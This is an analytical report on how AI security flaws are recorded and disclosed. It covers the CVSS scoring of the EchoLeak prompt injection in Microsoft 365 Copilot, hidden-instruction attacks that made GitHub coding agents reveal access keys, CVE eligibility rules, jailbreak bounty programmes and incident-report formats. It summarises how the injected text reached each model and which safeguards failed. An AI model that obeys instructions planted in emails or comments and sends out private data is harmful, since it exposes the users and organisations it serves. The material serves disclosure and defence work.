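CVSS combines the first four components into an exploitability score, which is 3.9 here for both organisations. It calculates an impact score from the damage, which is 4.7 for Microsoft and 3.6 for the NVD. The NVD rated the scope as unchanged, so its total is the sum of the two scores, 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5. Microsoft rated the scope as changed, in which case CVSS multiplies the sum by 1.08, so its total is (3.9 + 4.7) × 1.08, or about 9.3. If the NVD had rated the scope as changed and kept its other ratings, its score would have been 8.6.

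Scope is "changed" if the damage reaches beyond the faulty component. If Copilot is one component and the mailbox and file store are others, Microsoft is right that the scope changed. But Copilot searched only what the employee was already allowed to see, so one can also treat the whole service as a single component, as the NVD's rating implies. In older software, the boundary is often an explicit permission check. Here the model carried text from an untrusted email to trusted documents without breaking any file-access rule.

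Three sources disagree about how much the attack damaged integrity. The NVD says it did no damage, and Microsoft says it did a little. Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, a page of questions and answers, claims "the complete compromise of Copilot data integrity", which is hard to reconcile with an attack that copied data without changing it.

Complexity is the CVSS metric that fits this kind of attack least well, although the two organisations agreed on its rating. A low rating means that an attacker can expect to succeed repeatedly, and a high one means that success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. An attack on a language model may work only some of the time. If Copilot retrieved the email for 30% of an employee's questions and the model followed its instructions in 40% of those cases, the chance of a leak would be 12% per question. An attacker who wanted one director's files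 would probably fail on the director's first question, while an attacker who emailed 1,000 employees could expect about 120 leaks if each of them asked one question. CVSS allows only "low" or "high" in both cases and has no field for the 12% probability.

The CVSS user interaction component, which records whether anyone other than the attacker must take part, has a similar problem. "None" is a reasonable value because asking Copilot a question is ordinary use of the product, but the attack can't work on an employee who never uses Copilot.

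These two judgements greatly affect the score. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) lists a later information leak in Copilot with a score of 5.3. Its ratings match the NVD's for EchoLeak except that complexity is high and user interaction is required, so these two ratings account for the entire 2.2-point difference. Microsoft still labelled the later fault "critical" on its own severity scale, but a company that repairs faults in order of CVSS score would have given it low priority.

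### What the record tells another supplier

A company that sells a similar assistant for a rival office suite would learn from the CVE record that "Ai command injection" in Copilot let an outsider obtain information over a network. It would also learn the severity, the general type of weakness and the date. The record did not link to Aim's research for almost eight weeks. Ravia's article is much more useful, but it also leaves gaps.

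| What the other supplier needs to know | CVE record | Ravia's article |
|---|---|---|
| How the attacker's text reached the model | Missing | An email that Copilot's search retrieved |
| Which safeguards failed | Missing | The classifier, link removal, the list of approved domains and source references |
| Which model Copilot used | Missing | GPT-4, with no exact version |
| The system prompt | Missing | Missing |
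| How often the attack worked | Missing | Missing |
| Whether a customer's settings could have prevented it | Missing | No setting known |

The missing success rate limits what the other supplier can learn from its own tests. Suppose the supplier adapts the email to its assistant, tries it 20 times and sees no leak. If the attack worked on Copilot 90% of the time, the supplier's assistant is clearly more resistant. But if the attack worked only 5% of the time, an equally vulnerable assistant would have about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of showing no leak in 20 trials.

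The model version and the system prompt (the designer's standing instructions to the model) also matter because changing either can alter how readily a model follows instructions in an email. Microsoft has reason to keep the system prompt private, because it could help the next attacker. Publishing the model version and a success rate would reveal much less.

Aim's publications conflict on the last row. Ravia writes that, to the best of the team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. On its Q&A page, however, Aim mentions that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external emails. A reporting form with a field for workarounds would at least have prompted someone to resolve the conflict.

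The version field in the record contains only a dash. Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, so customers can't choose a version and had nothing to install. According to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*, Microsoft published the record purely for transparency. The field can be precise for software that customers install, even when the fault is prompt injection. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page lists three exact ranges of affected versions for CVE-2024-3303, a GitLab vulnerability from 2024.

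The two records also classify prompt injection under different types of weakness. GitLab's uses CWE-1427, which covers faulty handling of the input used to prompt a language model. MITRE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* (2024) added this type the year before EchoLeak became public. Microsoft first filed EchoLeak under command injection, a much older type, then switched in February 2026 to the still broader "injection", according to Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Microsoft had some reason to avoid CWE-1427, because under MITRE's guidance indirect prompt injection may belong elsewhere. But anyone who searches for language-model faults by CWE-1427 will miss EchoLeak, the best-known one.

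Automatic additions to the record can also mislead. CVEfeed lists four public exploits for EchoLeak, but two are general collections that are each linked to more than 800 vulnerabilities and existed before EchoLeak had a public record. On 16 November 2026, EPSS, a standard forecasting system, put the chance of seeing exploitation activity in the next 30 days at 7.2%, higher than for about 94% of vulnerabilities. Somebody may still try the old email, but Microsoft had repaired the only running copy of the service 18 months before that forecast.

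Readers also cannot tell from the records whether that repair held. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists another Copilot vulnerability, published four months after EchoLeak. It has the same 9.3 score, the same rating on every component and almost the same one-sentence description. This second vulnerability could be a new route to the data or the old one reopened.

### Three coding agents and no CVE

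In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack on three AI agents that work on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. The agents read proposed changes and comments, which can come from strangers on a public project, and run commands in an environment that holds the project's passwords and access keys. Guan and researchers at Johns Hopkins University hid instructions in titles and comments that made the agents reveal the keys on GitHub itself. Two of the agents started work automatically when the text arrived, but somebody had to assign the task to GitHub's agent.

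All three suppliers confirmed the findings and paid for them: $100 from Anthropic, $1,337 from Google and $500 from GitHub. Lyons (2026) reports in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that none of them assigned a CVE or published an advisory. GitHub classified the problem as a known architectural limitation. Anthropic had rated its severity at 9.4, slightly above Microsoft's score for EchoLeak. The suppliers did not answer Lyons's questions, so any explanation of why they did not assign a CVE is partly guesswork.

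Their decision can be defended on the grounds that a user who lets strangers' text reach the tool has misconfigured it. Anthropic warns in its documentation that the tool "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted changes. In its guidance for AI companies, the CVE Program advises against assigning an identifier when untrusted input can reach the software only in an unsupported installation.

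However, Anthropic updated the security section of that documentation after Guan's report. Somebody who had installed the tool earlier had no particular reason to read it again, whereas many companies check their software against the CVE list routinely. Guan told Lyons that he knew of users whose projects were fixed to a vulnerable version. Those users had to act to protect themselves, and Copilot's customers did not. Yet EchoLeak got the public record. (GitHub's agent is an exception, since it runs on GitHub's own infrastructure.)

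A researcher has few ways to overrule a supplier. Some suppliers, including Microsoft, which owns GitHub, are authorised to assign identifiers for their own products. If a supplier is not authorised and won't request an identifier, the researcher can request one directly from MITRE.

Practice on assigning CVEs varies even within one company. In August 2026, researchers showed that a single malicious problem report on GitHub could take over coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. This time Anthropic released several patches and assigned CVE-2026-54316, according to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*. Counting CVEs is a poor way to count prompt injection vulnerabilities, because EchoLeak's main chain has one identifier for what Ravia describes as three distinct vulnerabilities, and Guan's attack received no identifier even though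 it worked on three products.

### A closed path and an open weakness

Microsoft could close EchoLeak because the attack needed a particular sequence of faults. The underlying weakness remains because language models cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data. Gruss told Goldman that removing this weakness would take either ad hoc controls or a new design that separates instructions from data more clearly.

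The programmer Simon Willison had seen the same pattern in a dozen products before EchoLeak. Willison (2025), in a blog post about Ravia's article, attributes it to the combination of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. A supplier can block the theft by removing any one of the three, but each removal makes the product less useful. For instance, an assistant that ignores outside email can't summarise a customer's emailed complaint.

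Some repairs leave all three in place. According to Guan, Google responded to his report by adding protective instructions to the agent's prompt, and Anthropic blocked one command. He thought the attack on Anthropic's tool would still work in principle if reworded, though he did not attempt a full bypass. He would rather give each agent only the tools and credentials it needs for its task, so that an attacker can do less with a successful injection.

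In a table comparing possible defences, Reddy and Gujral expect that marking outside text as untrusted would not have stopped the zero-click theft by itself, but that strict limits on where the browser can send requests would have. This is informed opinion, because they state that they ran no experiments, although they describe the results as coming from "our tests" in one place and as theoretical in another. It agrees with stronger evidence from Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks got past a defence based on marking outside text.

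Limits on outgoing requests are only as good as the list of approved destinations. In June 2026, Microsoft dealt with another Copilot leak, CVE-2026-42824, which required an employee to click once on a link containing hidden instructions. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* reports no known exploitation and advises administrators to look for unusual connections to Bing's image services. Bing was already on the list of approved image sources that Ravia published a year earlier. Closing the Teams route did not affect the other services on that list, and any that would forward a request could also have been used to leak data.

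## Whether AI needs its own vulnerability reporting

EchoLeak received a CVE identifier, but an attack that worked on three coding agents did not. Suppliers may apply the existing rules inconsistently, or the rules may suit a different kind of fault. Bieringer and colleagues take the second view in the position paper *Mind the Gap*, writing that existing methods are "doomed to fail" for AI security.

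The paper contains two versions of this claim. The abstract's version requires that *adapting* existing processes fails, while the introduction's requires only that *applying* existing methods fails, which is much easier to defend. Bieringer and colleagues later write that it "remains undetermined" whether gradual adaptation could manage AI security incidents, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's version.

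Proponents of separate vulnerability reporting for AI reject two existing kinds of reporting. The first is general AI incident reporting, where draft standards build on an OECD format with 29 fields. These fields record who suffered harm and how, but none covers the attacker or the vulnerability. This objection is sound, though extra fields would meet much of it. The second is ordinary cybersecurity reporting, which they reject because of seven differences between AI and other software.

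### Seven differences, compared with cloud services and phishing

The first difference is that suppliers usually keep AI models and training data confidential, so outsiders can't easily verify a reported fault. Bieringer and colleagues write that CVE, by contrast, covers publicly available software, which others can inspect even if it is proprietary. But faults are also hard to verify in cloud services, which run on a supplier's own servers, and CVE covers those too. Notes from a CVE Program (2024) workshop describe new "technology-neutral" rules with the words "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!" CVE Board (2025) minutes from about ten weeks later mention plans for a conference panel on cloud vulnerabilities and "no-action CVEs", so the programme was still working out how to handle hosted services.

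Weaknesses in AI are also unusually widespread. Evasion can affect almost any model that accepts input, so a report that one more model is open to evasion adds little. Similarly, any organisation with email can receive phishing, and nobody requests a CVE identifier because employees can be deceived. The CVE Program already excludes some comparable cases. Under its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), getting past "inherently imperfect detection" should not normally count as a vulnerability, unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific fault. The Cylance bypass could be classified either way, because antivirus software is imperfect detection, but text from a single program made most malware look harmless, which resembles a specific fault.

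A widespread weakness can still be worth recording product by product if each supplier can remove it. SQL injection, for example, occurs in many products, and programmers know how to fix it. Bieringer and colleagues argue that repairs for AI are much less mature. Reliable defences against evasion exist for some small models, but for larger ones it is hard even to evaluate a defence. Coordinated disclosure delays publication so that suppliers can repair a weakness first, and if no repair is possible, that delay has no natural end.

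How far this applies depends on the fault. Microsoft closed EchoLeak without making its model immune to prompt injection. Jailbreaks are more disputed. Google has said fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both statements can be true, because a supplier can block a known attack method without removing the weakness behind it. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences, most failed.

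Bieringer and colleagues argue that AI attacks could produce far more incidents than ordinary security attacks, because each malicious input can be an attack and there may be hundreds of ways to compute one. They accept that ordinary security incidents are currently more common. A company may involve its engineers, lawyers and press office in responding to a serious software vulnerability, but it could not do this for every malicious prompt.

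This argument confuses incidents with vulnerabilities. Many messages may exploit the same fault in one assistant, but there is only one vulnerability to report. Phishers also send messages in huge numbers, and defenders deal with them in bulk. The volume of ordinary vulnerabilities is no longer low either. The CVE list gained more than 67,000 entries between January and 18 September 2026, and one projection for the full year is 96,000 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*). Reports need to be quick to file and process whether or not they concern AI.

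Attribution problems have fewer parallels outside AI. Engineers can often trace a software fault to part of a program or to a library it uses. A model's behaviour may come from poisoned data, poor data, reused parameters or the training code, and it may be impossible to prove which. An engineer can undo a code change and see whether the fault disappears, but retraining a model without the suspect data costs far more and can lead the engineer to blame the wrong data. Bieringer and colleagues also say that it is harder to identify who attacked an AI system, but attackers are often hard to identify after ordinary computer break-ins too.

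The same AI component can also appear in many products, and the effects of a fault depend on the product. A vision system that confuses red and green is dangerous in a car but much less so at a supermarket checkout that sorts apples. The same is true of faults in software libraries. Speakers at an online forum held by the CVE Program (2026) in July described how hard it is to match a fault in a component to the products that contain it. AI makes this harder because developers often train a component further before using it, which may or may not remove the fault.

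The last difference is that AI security is hard to separate from ordinary security. A thief can copy a model by querying it or steal the file, and practitioners often treat the two as one problem because the loss is similar. Bieringer and colleagues want reports to establish which method the attacker used. That would be useful, but it is a weak argument for a separate scheme, because a company that has just found a copy of its model online may not know how the thief got it, and so would not know which scheme to report to. EchoLeak would also have been hard to assign to one scheme, because it needed both a model that followed an attacker's instructions and conventional web faults.

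Bieringer and colleagues expect AI agents to widen most of these differences. An agent may contain several models, which makes it harder to tell which one failed. Its behaviour also depends on the tools and environment it had at the time.

Attribution is the difference most specific to AI, followed by the difficulty of repair. Both make the record of a fault harder to complete and its publication date harder to choose, but people can still give the fault a shared name.

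### What the paper would put in place

Bieringer and colleagues propose recording the weaknesses that attackers exploit, rather than all those that exist. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue already lists general attack techniques. Nobody can test a model on every possible input, so testers could use examples of real attacks to decide where to start.

This proposal is the strongest part of the paper. It is to record incidents, whereas CVE catalogues vulnerabilities, so it doesn't require anyone to replace CVE. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security told the July forum that CVE exists to solve a naming problem. An incident scheme could use CVE's names where they exist and add what happened. The US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities already does a little of this for ordinary software.

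They also propose "disclosure datasets", in which organisations would collect harmful prompts and other attack data and share them in batches. Suppliers would split the cost of preparing the data and use the data in their next round of improvements. The disadvantage is delay. If a batch appeared every three months, other suppliers would learn of an attack six weeks after it was found, on average. That may be acceptable for another variation on a known jailbreak, but a new attack that exposes customers' data would need a faster route.

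To keep a company's model and data secret, an investigator would find the root cause of an incident and reproduce it on a public model with different data. For example, if a certain string makes a company's language model repeat private training text, the company could show that similar strings have the same effect on a public model. Other suppliers could then test their own models. This works only if the investigator has found the true cause, which Bieringer and colleagues accept may be hard or impossible. A failed reproduction would also be hard to interpret, because the public model might lack the fault.

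If the attack data can be published and only the model is secret, the company could train a substitute that behaves like the original. This is a form of distillation, which suppliers otherwise try to prevent. The substitute might also reveal some of what the owner wants to protect. Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that could show that a model gave a certain output without revealing the model. Bieringer and colleagues say the use of such proofs with AI is still at a very early stage.

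An independent organisation would receive the reports and certify that a substitute model reproduces the original fault. It would publish sensitive information only in aggregate and give researchers controlled access to the unpublished details. Bieringer and colleagues are wary of giving this job to one national government, citing MITRE's warning in April 2025 that US funding for the CVE programme was running out. They also prefer an independent body to insurance companies. They recommend regular audits to build trust, but leave open who would pay and why suppliers would hand over information that might embarrass them.

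### How far CVE already covers AI

The older CVE definition of a vulnerability refers to a weakness in code, but the one in the CVE Program's current rules doesn't mention code. It covers weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, and "conditions or behaviors" that allow someone to violate a security policy. A model's response to a malicious email can fit that definition.

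By October 2025 the programme's AI working group had drafted a playbook on when AI vulnerabilities should get identifiers, according to minutes of the CVE Board (2025). The draft covered prompt injection and unsafe ways of loading model files. The group emphasised that most problems arise in applications that use models rather than in the models. This fits EchoLeak and the Instagram account thefts, where the damage depended on what the assistant could reach or change.

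NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, similarly argues that models don't fit the purpose of CVE, but that deliberately backdoored models may be an exception because the altered parameters are a specific object that people can track.

The table applies the current rules to several kinds of fault. The answers are interpretations, and organisations that assign identifiers have some discretion.

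| Fault | Eligible for a CVE identifier? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A program runs code hidden in a model file | Yes | The attacker gains access through a fault in the program |
| Prompt injection makes an assistant expose private data | Yes | It damages confidentiality |
| Altered malware gets past a detector | Normally no | Detection is inherently imperfect |
| Somebody has planted a backdoor in a distributed model | Possibly | The rules allow identifiers for products modified to become malicious |
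| A jailbreak makes a chatbot give forbidden advice | Unclear | It breaks a policy, but perhaps not a security policy |
| A chatbot gives biased answers | No | There is no security impact |

MITRE has also added a category for weaknesses in AI products to CWE, the related list of weakness types. One CWE entry covers insecure settings for how a generative model produces its output.

The CVE programme's rules are broad enough for many AI vulnerabilities, but suppliers' own policies can be narrower, so whether a record appears still depends a good deal on the supplier. OpenAI is a CVE numbering authority, an organisation that may assign identifiers. Its *CVE assignment policy* (2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations, policy bypasses and misconfigurations, and the company generally won't reserve an identifier for faults on its own servers. Microsoft repaired EchoLeak on its own servers, so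 a similar fault in ChatGPT would probably get no identifier under this policy.

The CERT Coordination Center has extended its existing reporting system to AI. It accepts reports of AI vulnerabilities through VINCE, the platform it already uses to coordinate software disclosures. Its staff and a specialised AI team review each report, contact affected suppliers if necessary, and can issue CVE identifiers and public notes, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. The university, which runs the centre, describes the process favourably but does not report how many AI cases it has handled or how long repairs took.

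Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the university's software institute, compares AI with industrial control systems and cloud computing, which also had to merge with security practice. She thinks AI researchers should study established security practice and change the parts that don't suit AI. *Mind the Gap* uses stronger language, but its practical proposals are similar. Palo Alto Networks, which employs one of the paper's co-authors, likewise calls in *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* for AI vulnerability standards within CVE.

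### Faults in AI and faults found by AI

Several 2026 reforms of vulnerability records mention AI, but they mostly respond to AI tools that find faults in ordinary software. A fault that Claude finds in a web browser is a browser vulnerability, so it raises none of the problems of secret training data or unrepeatable answers.

On 12 August, the US standards institute NIST asked for advice on modernising the National Vulnerability Database. Its 30 questions cover what the database should change and how it should use AI and automation (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). The database imports CVE records within about an hour, but analysts then add severity scores and affected versions. On 22 September, the cybersecurity agency CISA published a framework for improving the CVE programme. Mascellino reports that the framework suggests metrics, such as the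 share of records that meet quality criteria, but sets no targets or deadlines.

The CVE programme also designed a six-month pilot, the *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, for leading AI companies that find faults in other suppliers' products. A participating company must have people validate its findings. If a product's supplier isn't a numbering authority, the company may publish a record after 72 hours, provided nobody else has. The pilot doesn't settle whether a jailbreak of the company's own model should get a record.

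These reforms still affect reports about AI systems, because the same organisations handle those too. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for the July forum. Participants complained of duplicates, false reports and AI-written submissions that were long and hard to assess. A report about a language model may take dozens of trials to confirm, and it joins the same queue. Better records would help with AI faults too, especially if the quality criteria covered details such as the exact model version and how often the attack worked. Participants supported more work on data standards but reached no clear consensus on wider changes to the programme.

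### Reporting every flaw

A third group objects to limiting reports to security. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, point out that many serious reports of bias would not meet the usual definition of a vulnerability. They propose the term "flaw" for unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope the designer defined. Their process adapts coordinated disclosure and adds an independent panel to settle disputes.

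The proposal largely extends existing practice. On AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* page, Cattell describes the process as the minimum changes needed to reuse CVE for machine learning, and says it was mostly untested. Participants in a public hacking event later tried some of it. The definition is weak when a supplier describes its model's purpose vaguely, because little behaviour is then clearly outside that purpose, and the panel would have to decide what the supplier should have promised.

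In 2025, 34 authors developed the idea for general-purpose AI. Longpre and Appel summarise the 34 authors' three main proposals in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* as a standard report, protection for researchers and a centre to coordinate disclosure. The standard report would include how often the bad output appears, which neither the CVE record nor Aim's article gave for EchoLeak.

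The protection is for outside researchers who have no contract with the supplier. A supplier's terms may ban "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, and these bans, if read broadly, could cover a researcher who sends thousands of test prompts. Longpre and Appel want suppliers to offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action unless there is evidence that the researcher broke the supplier's rules for testing. This would remove one reason researchers don't report flaws, but one supplier's promise can't bind another whose model has the same flaw.

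At present, a researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several models may tell only one supplier, which has little incentive to warn its competitors. The coordination centre would pass the report to everyone affected. This would also make a leak more likely, because each recipient might disclose the flaw before all of them have repaired it. If 12 organisations each had a 2% chance of leaking it, independently of one another, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. Telling only one supplier would reduce that risk but leave the other 11 organisations unprepared if an attacker found the same flaw.

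A single channel for all flaws suits people who can't tell whether they have found a security problem. For example, a jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon can be dangerous without exposing anyone's data or disabling anything. But not all flaws should be handled the same way. Delaying publication of an exploitable fault keeps it from attackers, whereas people who receive biased decisions may benefit from learning about the bias at once. A security team may also be poorly placed to decide what counts as a flaw, because that involves judging what behaviour is acceptable.

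### What suppliers and coordinators have adopted

Some of the same people have since built a tool, described in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They first compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts, including staff at AI companies. The systems' forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. A researcher reporting a flaw in models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to all three companies and the CERT Coordination Center would have had to complete at least 30 required fields across four forms.

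FLARE-AI has six required fields and accepts any kind of flaw. Reporters say whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it, then see only the relevant questions. A third question identifies child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess, and reporters are directed to the appropriate authorities. Other software can read the finished report.

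Sean McGregor and Kevin Paeth, who helped write *Mind the Gap*, contributed to this tool, which connects to the CERT Coordination Center's existing process. So at least some supporters of separate AI reporting are also willing to build on existing systems.

When FLARE-AI launched on 1 July 2026, it delivered reports to only a few organisations, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). Longpre and colleagues asked security researchers to file reports on real flaws and used their comments to improve its reporting form, but have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

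Suppliers have adopted the proposals unevenly. The table shows how they handled jailbreak reports in August 2026, mostly according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

| Supplier | Route for reporting jailbreaks |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A closed, confidential bounty for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction; an open, unpaid programme for cyberattack jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 |
| OpenAI | A closed, confidential bounty for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction |
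| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaints form; its security programme excludes jailbreaks but accepts some other prompt attacks |
| Meta | Excluded from its security programme |
| SpaceXAI | Excluded from its bounty; a general safety email address |

The closed programmes pay for findings, but participants must sign agreements that forbid them to publish without consent. Anthropic's agreement covers "even resolved" jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that these agreements don't clearly allow a researcher to warn another supplier. Both find jailbreaks themselves, so they would benefit from better terms, but they quote the restrictions in the companies' own words.

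Anthropic's open programme is much closer to coordinated disclosure. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other suppliers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, because Anthropic set up the programme after the US government reportedly brought about the suspension of access to Fable 5 over its cyber capabilities. That would explain why Anthropic still handles weapons-related jailbreaks in a closed programme, although the company may also consider those more dangerous to discuss.

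Elsewhere, researchers may get no answer. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that worked across many harmful subjects, including redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that suppliers may avoid acknowledging reports because a written record could help someone sue them later. They give no direct evidence that this happened here, and an understaffed safety team could also explain the lack of a reply.

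Legal protection for researchers has advanced less than the reporting tools. Testing for harmful outputs can still breach a supplier's usage rules, and a safe harbour written for security research may not cover jailbreaks if the security programme excludes them. FLARE-AI can't protect people who file reports through it. It also doesn't keep a central register, so a flaw outside CVE's scope could be reported to a dozen organisations and have a different reference number, or none, at each.

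## A report format built with practitioners, and the ETSI specifications

Public accounts of attacks on AI often leave out what another supplier would need to know, and a standard form could prompt people to include it. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer and colleagues) proposes the most detailed such form, a taxonomy with 35 fields in two linked records. In March 2026 the European standards body ETSI published a record format for AI incidents of all kinds. A reporter can complete every required field without explaining how an attack worked, which ETSI plans to cover in a separate security record.

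### Twelve calls and a trial

In mid-2024, the researchers held twelve calls of 30 to 60 minutes with experts in AI red teaming (attacking a system to test it), the security industry, AI governance and market oversight. They asked each expert for a "wish list" of what a report should contain. They compared the answers with one another and with existing databases, the research literature and model cards (documents in which developers describe their models).

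Half of the experts wanted reports to give the type of model, and half wanted evidence of the attacker's intent. A quarter asked for the exact version, and a quarter for the security measures already in place. Only one expert each mentioned hardware, the system prompt, and who had access to the data and the model.

Bieringer and colleagues justify making only twelve calls with a rule from usability research that about ten people are enough. But several topics came from only one expert each, so further calls would probably have produced more topics. A topic that 5% of such experts would raise has a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of not coming up in twelve calls. The comparison with databases and the literature may have caught some of the missing topics.

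Two of the researchers then used a first version to describe 16 incidents, and changed the questions, sections and explanations as a result. In early 2025 they sent a later version to the original experts and some new ones. Their comments led to no significant changes. Several experts promised to try the form on their own organisations' incidents, but the paper includes no results from this. Four of the experts became co-authors, so their approval is not an independent assessment.

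### The linked records

The vulnerability record has 17 fields and the incident record has 18.

| Part | Fields |
|---|---|
| Both records: basic details | Identifier, reporter, organisation, date, links between vulnerabilities and incidents |
| Vulnerability: the AI system | Model type, version and specification; intended use; origin of the data, parameters and code; hardware; system prompt |
| Vulnerability: the attack | Method; whether it targeted only the model |
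| Incident: circumstances | Physical setting or not; stage in the system's life; actual use; who had access; security measures; fail-safe measures; attacker's intent |
| Incident: consequences | Rules broken; harm; effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability; whether other systems could be affected |
| Both records: appendix | Comments; for incidents, also links to similar cases |

The format includes fields on origin so that people can warn others at risk. If an attacker poisoned a public dataset, every company that trained on it may have the same backdoor, and those companies can check for it if a report names the dataset.

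The field on security measures can show whether a defence failed or didn't apply. In the paper's example, a company had trained its model to resist changes that were small at every point of the input. The attacker limited the overall size of the change instead, so a few points could change a lot. Another company with the same defence would learn that it needs to cover this kind of change too.

For EchoLeak, the form would have called for the system prompt and the exact model version, which neither the CVE record nor the discoverers' article gave. However, the form has no field for how often an attack works, the other important gap in EchoLeak's public record. It also has no fields for how the operator noticed the attack or responded to it. A reporter could put all this under "comments", but free text is hard to search and compare.

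Reporters can use a pseudonym or stay anonymous. Bieringer and colleagues say that issuing the identifiers and checking the reports requires a governing body similar to the organisations that assign CVE numbers.

### Whether different people fill it in alike

Three of the researchers used the improved form to describe the same five incidents from existing databases. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which for two people is

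J = tags that both used / all the different tags that either used

Suppose two people each give an incident six tags. Both choose "evasion", "image classifier", "online shop", "public queries" and "integrity", but one adds "financial loss" and the other "damaged reputation". They use seven different tags between them and share five, so J = 5/7, or about 0.71. The mean in the test was also 0.71, with the five incidents scoring between 0.65 and 0.78. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers extended the index to three people.

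The three disagreed most about the type of harm, a subject on which two of them had much less background than the third. The researchers took this as a sign that the form needs guidelines. They also disagreed about whether an incident could affect other AI systems, and they know of no standard method for determining this.

If the five incidents were a random sample, the spread of scores would suggest a 95% interval of very roughly 0.64 to 0.78 for the average agreement among these three people. That is fairly precise, but five incidents are too few to show which fields work. If a field caused trouble in 20% of incidents, there would still be about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that it caused none in these five. The index also doesn't correct for chance agreement, and two people guessing on a yes-or-no field will agree half the time.

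The choice of people and material matters more than the number of incidents. The three had helped to design the form, so they knew what each question meant. They also worked from published descriptions, whereas in practice a supplier and its customer might each report the same attack using different facts from their own logs. The test did not measure how well such reports would match.

The researchers also tried ChatGPT on cases from the AI Incident Database. Its agreement with the human coders was around 0.55, roughly the score for two lists of seven tags that have five in common (5 shared tags out of 9 distinct ones). They concluded that language models should only assist people with this work, and that software could instead copy details from model cards. The paper doesn't give the version of ChatGPT or the number of cases, so the result is a poor guide to what current models can do.

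### Too many questions, and no agents

Early feedback described the form as bureaucratic. Some questions cover information that a reporter may not have or that a company may not want to share. Bieringer and colleagues reply that organisations can drop any question, but if each organisation drops different ones, the reports become hard to compare. If reporters filled in each optional field half the time, independently of the others, only one report in eight would contain the attack method, the access and the security measures together. Among 32 incidents, that would leave four for studying which measures stop which attacks. The researchers say it is still an open question which fields should be mandatory.

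The taxonomy also doesn't yet cover AI agents, or systems with several models or components. This is a serious gap because many recent attacks depended on what an assistant could do with its tools. For a hijacked coding agent, the most useful facts might be which commands it could run, which passwords it could read and whether a person had to approve its actions. The access field covers who could reach the AI system, but not what the system could access. In early 2026 the researchers were collecting comments from another 20 experts for a version that covers agents.

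### The OECD's 29 criteria and ETSI's common record

ETSI started from a framework for all AI incidents, whether or not they involve an attacker. An international group of more than 60 experts began work on it in 2023, according to *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence*, a page from the British standards body BSI. The group's work led to OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, which has 29 criteria meant to help policymakers identify high-risk systems and understand AI's effects on people and the planet. People reporting an incident can therefore record the country, the industry, the people affected and any effect on human rights.

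ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) turns the 29 criteria into a data record and adds a version number, for a total of 30 fields. Eight are required:

- the version of the record format
- a title
- a description
- how the AI system relates to the incident, such as "direct cause" or "contributing factor"
- information about the person or organisation reporting
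- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

Seven of these are the criteria that the OECD made mandatory. The format is called AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE).

The specification still needs corrections. A binding annex contains a template that software could use to check reports, but the printed template is not valid code because commas and closing quotation marks are missing. The list of severity levels includes "incident" twice and omits the OECD's highest level, "disaster", though a reporter can type it in as free text. These mistakes are easy to correct, but if developers correct them separately, their programs may not accept one another's reports.

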